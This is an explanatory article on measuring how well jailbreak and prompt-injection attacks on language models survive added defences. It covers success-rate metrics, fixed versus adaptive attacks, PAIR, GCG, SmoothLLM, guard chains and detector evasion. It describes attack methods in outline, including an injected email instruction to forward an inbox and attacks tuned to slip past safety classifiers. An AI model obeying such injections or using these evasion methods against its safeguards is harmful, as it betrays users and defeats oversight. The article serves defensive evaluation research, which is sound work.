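# Testing whether attacks on language models survive added defences

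## Attacks, defences and the success rate with and without each defence

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies offer these models as chatbots and as agents, which read emails, files and web pages and act on them through software tools. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests and to follow instructions from the user, not instructions in the material they read. Attackers try to get around this training in two ways. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox.

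Usage varies a little. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on the company's own models, treats a jailbreak as one type of "direct" prompt injection and calls the email case "indirect". For testing, the important difference is who the attacker is. A refusal is usually the right outcome in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but not in an injection, where the user has done nothing wrong and still wants the summary. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence which stops the attack by dropping the user's task has not solved the problem.

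### Where a defence can act

The easiest place to add a defence is the prompt. A developer can add a warning to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or change how outside material appears in the model's input. In spotlighting, the developer puts marker tokens throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A second model can also paraphrase the outside text before the main model reads it, on the theory that many injections depend on their exact wording. Shi and colleagues found that a description of injection attacks placed before the retrieved text did little, but a warning placed after it did much better.

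Developers can also change the model itself by training it on attacks. For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind generated thousands of successful injections against its own model, paired each one with the reply a well-behaved model would have given, and trained on these pairs.

A filter is a separate program that reads what goes into the model or what comes out, and blocks whatever it classes as an attack. Many filters are small classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). A simpler kind, the perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so it catches strings of random-looking tokens but lets fluent English through.

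Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably redirected it, and the system flags the text. MELON runs the agent again but replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, the call probably came from the data rather than the user.

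The last option is to limit what the whole system can do. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, includes a simple version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. An agent that only has to summarise emails therefore never has access to the tool that sends them. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. It cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of the test cases.

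Researchers sort defences differently. He and colleagues list the same five places. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three families (prompt-level, filter-based and system-level). It classes some defences that train a model to ignore instructions in its data as "system-level", whereas He and colleagues would class them as "training". A claim that system-level defences hold up well can therefore refer to different defences in different papers.

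### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Some studies count attacker goals instead of attempts and allow several tries at each goal, which can change the success rate greatly. Some developers report the share of attacks that fail instead. According to the trade outlet VentureBeat, OpenAI's document for its GPT-5.5 model gives a robustness score, where higher is better.

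A judge decides which attacks count as successes in the numerator of the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The judge may be a person, a search for certain words, or another language model. Its decision is a proxy for what people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a policy, and can be a poor one. The success rate is therefore an estimate of how likely a given kind of attacker with given goals is to succeed, and both the sample of prompts and the judge can make it inaccurate.

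Injections are easier to judge than jailbreaks because software can check what happened. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo's checks inspect the simulated environment after the run to see, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was moved. Researchers must still decide what counts as success. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model actually issues the function call, with the attacker's address and the private data in it; printing the call as text is not enough. When the defence includes a classifier, the classifier must also have missed the attack.

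The undefended rate is the success rate on the same model and tasks with the defence switched off. Without it, a low rate under a defence is close to meaningless. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of visual rendering as a defence against injection, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded with the default system prompt, so any defence tested with that prompt could have appeared perfect. According to the logs, the agent often put off financial actions because the request left details out. The researchers had to add an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

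A model can also seem safe because it is not capable enough to carry out an attack. In the AgentDojo experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection had led them to attempt it. One way to check for this, which the benchmark supports, is to give the model each attacker goal as an ordinary user request and see whether it can complete the task.

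### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden requests, each wrapped in the same jailbreak. With no defence, 80 succeed. Behind a filter, 8 do. With paraphrasing in place of the filter, 40 do. Call the undefended rate U and the rate under a defence D. Three summaries are in common use:

- drop in percentage points = U − D
- relative reduction = (U − D) ÷ U
- survival rate = prompts that succeed both without and with the defence ÷ prompts that succeed without it

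| Condition | Successes out of 100 | Drop | Relative reduction | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | – | – | – |
| Filter | 8 | 72 points | 90% | 10% |
| Paraphrasing | 40 | 40 points | 50% | 50% |
| Filter, attack rebuilt | 60 | 20 points | 25% | does not apply |

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests without a filter, and 8 of those 80 still succeed when the filter is added. One paper might report this as an 8% success rate across all requests, and another might report that 10% of the working attacks survive. Both figures are correct, but a reader could mistake them for a difference between two filters.

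The survival rates in the table are accurate only if every prompt that succeeds under the defence also succeeded without it. That is a reasonable assumption for a filter, which can only block. Paraphrasing, however, changes the text and might by luck turn a failed prompt into a working one. If 4 of the 40 successes came from the 20 prompts that had failed before, only 36 of the original 80 successes survived, and the survival rate is 45%, not 50%. The tester can detect this only by recording the results for each prompt.

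A prompt that worked once may also fail the next time with nothing changed, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. If each of the 100 prompts had an 80% chance of working on any given run, about 80% would "survive" a second run with no defence. A careful tester repeats the undefended run to find out how much of the loss is due to chance.

Rankings can also depend on whether a reduction in attack success is given in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported results for prompt injections against its browser agent. With improved safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 12.0% to 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku had the larger drop in percentage points (9.6 against 6.6), but Opus had the larger relative reduction (82.5% against 80%). Each rate is based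 on two or three thousand attempts, so the difference in relative reduction could be chance.

The measured benefit of a defence depends even more on whether the company counts attempts or scenarios. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests of injections in coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. For the older Opus 4.8 with its step-by-step reasoning off, safeguards that inspect incoming data cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 4.11%, a relative reduction of 76%. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 38 to 26, a reduction of 32%.

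### What the defence costs

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it also stops the system from completing ordinary tasks. A test should therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack, the share of users' tasks it completes while an attack is present. For utility under attack, AgentDojo counts a task only if the agent finishes it without any side effect that the attacker wanted. He and colleagues count any user task that gets done, so an agent that writes the summary the user asked for and also leaks the inbox would pass on their measure and fail on AgentDojo's.

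In the AgentDojo experiments, several prompt-based defences raised benign utility, perhaps because they put more weight on the user's original instructions. The injection detector lowered it considerably through false alarms. The detector also aborted the agent whenever it flagged something, so the user's task went unfinished even when the detection was correct.

Most filters have a threshold, and the tester can adjust it to lower the attack's success rate, but the filter then blocks more ordinary text. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise plotting the whole trade-off rather than a single point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences of image classifiers and similar systems. In the invented example, the 8% success rate with the filter would be a much better result if the filter blocked 1 ordinary request in 1,000 than if it blocked 1 in 5.

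### Two questions

Suppose the attacker learns about the filter, rewrites the jailbreak to evade it, and succeeds on 60 of the 100 requests (the last row of the table). The survival rate no longer applies, because these are new prompts rather than old ones that still worked after the filter was added.

The 8% correctly measures whether this attack still works, which is what an operator wants to know when a particular set of jailbreaks is circulating online. The 60% is evidence about whether the defence is strong, which also depends on how it handles prompts nobody has written yet.

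The gap between the two is a matter of logic. Write r(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. The old attack, a₀, gives one value, r(a₀, d). The strength of the defence depends on the largest value that any permitted attack can reach, and

max over a of r(a, d) ≥ r(a₀, d)

A test with one attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, but no upper bound. The original test showed that the filter's worst case is at least 8%, and the rebuilt attack raised that bound to 60%. Testing more old prompts that fail does not provide an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues point out that one can estimate an average by taking the mean of a few hundred sampled cases, but that no such shortcut exists for a worst case.

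The table also doesn't show which of the two defences is better. The original attack succeeds less often against the filter (8%) than against paraphrasing (40%). The attack rebuilt to beat the filter succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody has rebuilt the attack against paraphrasing, so there is no equivalent figure to compare.

The threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, determines which attacks are permitted. Those resources include the query budget, the number of times an attack may call the target system. A defence that works well against an attacker limited to ten queries may work poorly against one allowed ten thousand.

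### Kinds of attack and levels of access

A fixed attack set consists of prompts written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. A transferred attack is a prompt built against one system, often the undefended model, and then tried on another. An adaptive attack is one the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

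The attacker in AutoDojo never learns which defence is running. A language model writes candidate injections, observes how many user tasks each one hijacked, and tries again. Every trial passes through the live defence, so the injections still come to fit it. In the threat model of He and colleagues, the attacker also knows every technical detail except secret credentials.

Labels in published results are worth checking against the procedure. Anthropic's coding figures appear in a part of the system card about adaptive attackers, but the company optimised the attacking agent on an earlier set of models and then used it against the latest ones. The test therefore at least partly measures how well attacks transfer from one set of models to another.

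Access to the model is a separate matter from knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With full access ("white-box"), the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states, and can compute which small change to the input would push the output the desired way.
- With output scores, the attacker can send any input and receives the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs, enough to tell a near miss from a hopeless try.
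- With text only, the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing else.

Shi and colleagues call the middle level "grey-box" and note that outsiders can often approximate the scores by indirect means.

In their work on Gemini 2.5, the team took 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on the newly trained Gemini 2.5. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. This was a transferred attack, and the 92% is not quite an undefended rate, since the two models differ in more than their training against injections. The team then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The best injection in an email scenario succeeded 53.6% of the time, and the best in a calendar scenario succeeded 94.6% of the time. Each of these rates is for a single injection in one scenario, so they are not directly comparable with the 18%, but the team concluded that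 without the new attacks it would have overestimated the model's resistance to injections.

The most successful method used only the model's text. A method that used output scores and appended random tokens succeeded 4.2% of the time in the email scenario and 0% in the calendar scenario. If the team had run only that method, it would have measured a success rate near zero, even though the test was adaptive and the attacker had more access.

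## The case for testing against a fixed set of attacks

The Gemini tests also show a weakness of adaptive testing, because the measured attack success rate depended heavily on which attack method the tester used. If two labs each run an adaptive test on their own filter, and one reports a 10% success rate and the other 30%, the lower figure may be due to a better filter or only to a weaker attack.

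A fixed attack set takes the tester's skill out of the comparison. Every defence is tested on the same prompts, so if 8 of 100 get through one filter and 30 get through another on the same model, the difference comes from the filters or from chance. Anyone who has the prompts can repeat the test.

Replaying a stored prompt takes one call to the system, however long the prompt took to find. A developer can therefore replay a fixed set of attacks after every update to a model or a filter, and catch regressions, where an update reopens a vulnerability that an earlier version had closed. An adaptive test is less suited to catching regressions, because a rise in its success rate between two versions may be due to a weaker model or a stronger attacker.

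Some attackers also only reuse known attacks, which a fixed set can include. In 2023 people shared jailbreak templates on a website called Jailbreak Chat, and using one took no skill beyond pasting in a request. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried the site's most popular template on 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 90 of them with Vicuna, an open chatbot, and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The team thinks OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. For an operator worried about people who copy and paste, the success rate of the published template is the right measurement.

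A fixed set is also enough to reject a defence. If half of the old prompts in a set still work, the tester doesn't need a cleverer attacker to show that the defence is weak. Running a fixed set takes fewer resources, so it makes sense to run it on every defence and use the cleverer attacker only on those that pass.

### How attack papers fill in the table

Papers that introduce a new attack often include a table showing the success rate of each attack against each defence. To fill it in, the researchers build prompts on an undefended model, then send the same prompts through each defence.

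Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, did this for an attack called PAIR. The models are long out of date, but later papers still follow the procedure. PAIR uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker model receives all of this before it writes its next prompt. The team ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so an attack on one request used at most 90 calls. They compared PAIR with GCG, which appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. PAIR's prompts are ordinary English, unlike GCG's strings, which look like gibberish.

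PAIR gets feedback from its target, which in this test was the undefended model. The team then gave the finished prompts to two defended versions and described this as evaluating the defences "statically".

One of the defences was a perplexity filter. The language model behind it gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

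If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Less likely tokens give a higher perplexity. The filter blocks anything above a threshold, which the PAIR team set at the highest perplexity of any of their 100 plain requests, so none of those requests could trigger it.

The other defence was SmoothLLM, which has three steps and relies on the fragility of GCG's strings. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SMOOTHLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in a string could bring its success rate below 1%.

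1. Make several copies of the incoming prompt and randomly change a share of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies from the winning side.

The PAIR test used ten copies with 10% of the characters changed. If each altered copy of a prompt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that more than half of the ten work is under 1%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 97%. Voting thus protects against prompts that usually fail when altered, but slightly raises the success rate of those that usually still work. Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee, which assumes that an attack string always fails once enough of its characters have changed.

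The table gives the number of successes out of 100 requests.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 88 | 4 | 51 | 48 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 3 | 17 | 40 |
| GCG | None | 56 | 2 | 57 | 4 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG from 56 successes to 3 but PAIR only from 88 to 81. SmoothLLM did more against PAIR, though 39 requests still succeeded. The Llama-2 results add almost no evidence, because a "100% reduction" there means a drop from four or two successes to none. GCG also had only four successes on GPT-4 before any defence was added, because it needs access to a model's parameters and the team could only transfer strings built on Vicuna.

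The perplexity filter should let fluent English through, and on Vicuna it mostly did, but on GPT-3.5 it cut PAIR's successes from 51 to 17. JailbreakBench shows the same pattern with a different judge. Under the filter, PAIR stayed at 69% on Vicuna but fell from 71% to 17% on GPT-3.5. Perhaps the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were in more unusual English. Or perhaps many of them had worked by luck and failed when they were sent again, in which case the filter had little to do with the drop. A second undefended run would help separate these explanations, but neither table includes one.

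Chao, Robey and colleagues conclude that PAIR is much harder to defend against than GCG. The static test better supports the narrower claim that PAIR still works against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, because each cell is a lower bound on what the attack could do if someone rebuilt it for the defence. It is less certain that PAIR beats GCG there, since both results are lower bounds and a rebuilt GCG might do much better than 5. A static test is weaker evidence for a defence than for an attack, because it can understate the attack and so make the defence look stronger than it is.

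The time and money needed to generate new attacks are a good reason to use a static test for GCG but a poor one for PAIR. GCG took 1.8 hours per request on a data-centre GPU, so generating new attacks for 100 requests would take about 180 GPU-hours for every defence. PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request. SmoothLLM multiplies the calls to the target by ten, and failed searches run longer than successful ones, but running PAIR directly against the defended models would probably have cost a few hundred dollars at most. PAIR also needs only the target's replies, so access was no obstacle.

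### What JailbreakBench stores

Repeating a static test requires the original prompts, and in 2024 these were often missing because researchers had withheld them for fear of misuse or crowd-sourced jailbreak websites had gone offline. Companies also kept changing the models behind their services. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues built JailbreakBench partly to make such tests easier to repeat. For each attack and model, its public repository holds the prompts, the model's responses and the judge's verdicts, so another team can replay the prompts or check the verdicts by hand. It also records the attack's settings and how many calls it made.

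The prompts target 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that misused donations. Testers use the harmless requests to spot defences that refuse everything, and the maintainers flag any defence or model that refuses more than 90% of them. The maintainers also forbid people who submit attacks or defences from using the benchmark's judge, since submitters could otherwise tune an attack to fool the judge without producing anything harmful.

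Publishing working jailbreaks carries a risk. The team responds that the code for most of the attacks was already public and that search engines could supply most of the information requested. They also showed their results to leading AI companies before release. They hope developers will train models on the stored prompts. That would be useful, but it would spoil the prompts as a test, because a model trained on them should do well on them whether or not it has become harder to attack in general.

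The benchmark's creators call replaying stored prompts "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and warn that it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. They supply standard versions of five defences but no standard attacks, because they expect attackers to tailor their methods to each defence.

### Why the choice of defences matters

A fluent attack can pass a perplexity filter but fail against other defences. On Vicuna, JailbreakBench records a 90% success rate for the popular Jailbreak Chat template, both with no defence and with the perplexity filter. SmoothLLM lowered the rate to 73%, and Erase-and-Check, which cuts pieces out of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains, lowered it to 1%. Researchers who tested the template only against the filter could have called it robust.

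Researchers who propose an attack also choose which defences to test it against, so a wider selection is useful. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests four defences. The paper's own attack replaces unremarkable words in a harmful request with similar ones, so that the model no longer focuses on the harmful words. The paper compares this attack with GCG and PAIR prompts built on a smaller Llama-2 model and transferred to a larger one. The table gives success rates on the larger model over 520 requests. The last column gives results for a version of the paper's attack adapted to each defence.

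| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Word replacement, fixed | Word replacement, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 56.2% | 100.0% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% | 53.2% | 69.4% | 87.1% |
| Safety classifier | 0.6% | 51.1% | 11.2% | 60.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 1.4% | 55.4% | 95.6% | – |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4 | 1.2% | 50.8% | 81.6% | 100.0% |

The safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, cut the success rate of the fixed version of the new attack to 11.2%. If the table had included only the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, that attack would have looked very hard to stop. The researchers then put the classifier inside the attack's search, so that it favoured wording the classifier would pass, and the success rate rose to 60.7%. Someone selling the classifier could have reported the 11.2% in good faith. The three defences tested against the adapted attack did rank in the same order as before, which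 supports using fixed sets, but three defences and one attack are weak evidence.

The GCG column is close to useless because only about 7 of the 520 transferred prompts worked with no defence. The other figures are probably too high, because Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. For GPT-4, they also reported a stricter measure, in which a language model checked for harmful content. Their attack's success rate was 63.6% on that measure, compared with 97.7% on the looser one.

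Old defences stay in these tables because researchers want figures they can compare with earlier papers. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) chose a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM to match a previous attack paper, nearly three years after the PAIR test. Their attack writes fluent prompts without querying the target. On 100 requests, the filter changed the attack's success rate from 86% to 85% on Llama 3, from 84% to 88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 96% to 97% on Gemma 3.

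A filter can only block prompts, so it cannot have caused the rise from 84% to 88%. The rise shows how much these figures can move by chance. SmoothLLM took the rate on Llama 3 from 86% to 95%, and the defence itself may have caused part of this increase, since majority voting favours prompts that keep working after small changes. A third defence, which edits the model's weights to strengthen refusals, lowered the rate to 69%. Dumitrescu and colleagues show that their attack gets past two defences designed to stop gibberish, which was predictable because the attack is fluent.

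### CASCADE: nineteen attacks and fifteen defences

A more careful fixed test would choose its attacks by a stated rule, give them equal resources and include modern defences. Luo and Han (2026) tried to do this in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, and also tested defences in combination. Their four-step study assumes an attacker who controls a single message and sees only the text of the reply.

Luo and Han began by sorting 19 attacks into five classes and running each attack on six undefended models. All attacks in a class had the same query budget, which ranged from 5 to 80 calls per request across the classes, and a request counted as jailbroken if any call succeeded. Equal budgets matter because repetition alone can raise the success rate. On Vicuna, 58 of 100 plain harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, succeeded within 5 tries, and 98 succeeded within 80. Luo and Han kept five attacks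 that did well. They dropped the class of prompts that ask the model to play a character, because these did worse than plain requests on the newer models.

Luo and Han then measured how much each defence lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions. The 15 defences are guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt, or guards that screen the reply. From each group, Luo and Han kept the four defences that best preserved quality, and likewise the four best pairs and the four best sets of three. They did not keep SmoothLLM.

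In the third step they ran the five attacks against the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which they chose because the undefended rates were high and the cost was low. They scored each defence by its relative reduction, with U and D as in the invented example, averaged over the set A of attacks:

average reduction = (1/|A|) × Σ over a in A of (Uₐ − Dₐ) ÷ Uₐ

The last step joined the preferred defences from different points into longer chains and scored those in the same way.

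| Defence | Average reduction | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the prompt | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the reply | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Two prompt guards, two reply guards | 94.6% | −7.8% |
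| Two prompt guards, safety reminder, three reply guards | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The changes in quality come from three other models, so the two columns do not describe the same systems. The longest chain in the table also added about two seconds to each answer.

Some of these results are useful even without an adaptive test. Two of the defences add an optimised string of text to the prompt, and each produced an average reduction of about 2%. A defence that barely affects existing attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones designed to beat it.

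Combining guards worked well because they missed different attacks. One of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, has a language model rewrite the request, and another, SequentialBreak, hides it in a series of other tasks. A pair of prompt guards let ReNeLLM through on about half of the requests and SequentialBreak on about a fifth. A pair of reply guards let ReNeLLM through on only about a tenth of the requests, but SequentialBreak on more than half. With both pairs, ReNeLLM succeeded on 4% of requests and SequentialBreak on 16% to 20%.

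Luo and Han also tried their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 mostly different requests. The longest chain in the table achieved average reductions of 100% and 96.3%, respectively. It also blocked about 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The models rejected none of these prompts without the chain.

### What the average hides

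The perplexity filter's 19.2% is an average over five attacks and isn't close to the result for any one of them. The filter cut one attack, which uses gibberish suffixes, by about 98% and had almost no effect on the other four, so the average is roughly a fifth of 98%. If two of the five attacks had used gibberish that the filter could catch, it would have scored nearly 40%. The average depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the defence, and real attackers have no reason to keep to that mix.

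The formula can also give similar scores to very different defences. On GPT-5.4-mini, the chain of two prompt guards and two reply guards scored 92.3%, and the lighter pair of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard scored 90.4%. Converted to counts, the results are 3 successes across all five attacks for the chain and 44 for the pair, 43 of them from ReNeLLM. An attacker who can pick the best of the five would therefore succeed far more often against the pair. The scores are close because one attack had succeeded on only 4 of the 200 requests without a defence. One of those 4 still got through the chain, so that attack's reduction was 75%, which took five points off the chain's average.

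### Whether the attacks could learn

Four of CASCADE's five attacks are fixed texts. One is labelled "Adaptive", after the title of the paper that introduced it, but Luo and Han took a finished template and suffix from that paper's code repository and sent them unchanged. The fifth, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to write new variants. Luo and Han do not say whether it uses the defended system's replies to do so.

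A query budget therefore means something different here than it does for an attacker who learns. The "Adaptive" text had 15 calls per request. It worked about 12% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, but because the model's replies vary, it worked on 44 of 100 requests within 15 tries. Most of this benefit from repetition disappears behind a prompt guard, which normally gives the same verdict each time it reads the same text. Prompt Guard 2 cut this attack from 100% to 0% on both models. An attacker with feedback could have used the remaining calls to find out what the guard would accept.

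A separate problem is that Luo and Han chose CASCADE's attacks by their success on undefended models. Their results show that success there can be a poor guide to success against a guard. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with no defence, the "Adaptive" text succeeded on every request and ReNeLLM on slightly fewer. Behind Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, the "Adaptive" text succeeded on none, and ReNeLLM on 43% and 57%.

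Any of the 14 discarded attacks might have done the same. One of them, TAP, refines its prompts through repeated rounds of writing, scoring and pruning. It was dropped because it averaged 45.5% on the undefended models, against 76.2% for ReNeLLM. Yet it had the best result in its class on Claude Sonnet 4, the hardest of the six models. An attack that improves by trial and error might be well suited to probing a new filter, but the selection rule doesn't take that into account.

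Luo and Han acknowledge that their rule may miss attacks that target particular defences. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence would look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too much compute. Their study used about 2,200 GPU-hours even with the short list. Both points are fair, but Luo and Han could have tested a few of the discarded attacks against the recommended combinations with little extra compute.

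Fixed attacks also become less effective over time. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, CASCADE's attacks had success rates near zero even without an added defence, which left almost nothing for a defence to reduce. Luo and Han therefore used older and smaller models. Testing a defence on a leading model with this method will require newer prompts.

The finding on combinations is still the study's most useful result for someone building a system, since it identifies guards that catch attacks the others miss. Critics of fixed sets reply that adaptive attackers have broken through stacked filters too. A stack is presumably still harder to beat than a single guard, because the attacker needs a prompt that passes every guard and still gets a useful answer. CASCADE's fixed texts were not designed to do this, so the 97.4% does not measure how much harder it is.

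## The case for attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who faces CASCADE's longest chain of guards doesn't have to use any of the five attacks that Luo and Han tried. The developer builds the defence first, so the attacker can study it before choosing what to send. An operator who expects such attackers needs to know the success rate of the strongest attack the threat model allows, which can't be measured with a list of older prompts.

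Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate. An attacker, however, searches for the failing input deliberately. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no method of attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

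Athalye and colleagues limit an adaptive attacker only by the threat model. This protects developers from unfair tests. If a developer claims only that a filter withstands attackers limited to ten queries, an attack that needs ten thousand doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical use.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual assumption about what an attacker knows comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about how it works except a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning because they think it is unreasonable to expect a defence's design to stay hidden.

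They set two conditions for the part that stays secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Fresh random choices on every run meet both conditions. A single random vector that the defender always adds to a classifier's output fails the second, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Data Sentinel's key is easy to replace. The neutral request in MELON's second run is harder to count as a secret, since it is part of a published design.

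Advocates of adaptive testing also give the attacker plenty of computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the first defence is not more robust. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as secure if an attacker with a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day.

### Ten detectors of altered images

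Much of the evidence for adaptive testing comes from image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "truck" or "7". An adversarial example is a picture with changes so small that people barely notice them, but which the classifier labels wrongly. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error:

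next picture = Proj( picture + α × normalised gradient of the loss )

The loss measures the error, α is the size of each step, and Proj keeps the change to the picture within the permitted limit. Attackers repeat the step tens or thousands of times.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. They used three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its parameters.

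Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had, so six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector caught 99% of pictures made with two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

Other detectors passed that test and failed only against attacks adapted to them. One research team had trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put adversarial examples in a separate class, and it caught 98.5% of those built on the unprotected classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the protected classifier. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes it made to the images were only 10% larger on average.

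A third detector checked the pictures of digits for unusual statistical patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the borders of the pictures, which are nearly always black in the original collection. Existing attacks happened to brighten the borders slightly, and the detector's developers had mistaken the resulting pattern for a property of all adversarial examples. An attacker who knew this could leave the borders unchanged.

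Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors when they had full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Developers then began to test against stronger gradient attacks, and some defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which had been claimed to resist an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. Attacks on these defences failed because the gradient gave no useful direction, even though adversarial examples still existed nearby. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

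Defences can spoil the gradient in three ways, and the team had an answer to each:

- Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some make random changes to the picture or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some pass the picture through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through that computation.

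One defence turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported that the classifier still labelled 80% of pictures correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that share to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

The developers' own results should have warned them that their attack with full access to the defended model was weak. Pictures built on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was more damage than the full-access attack had done. An attacker with full access can always use those transferred pictures too, so a good full-access attack would have done at least as much damage.

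Two of the nine defences, both forms of adversarial training, kept the accuracy their developers had claimed. Adaptive testing therefore separated stronger defences from weaker ones, although the accuracy claimed for these two was modest. The better known one retained 47% accuracy on small colour images.

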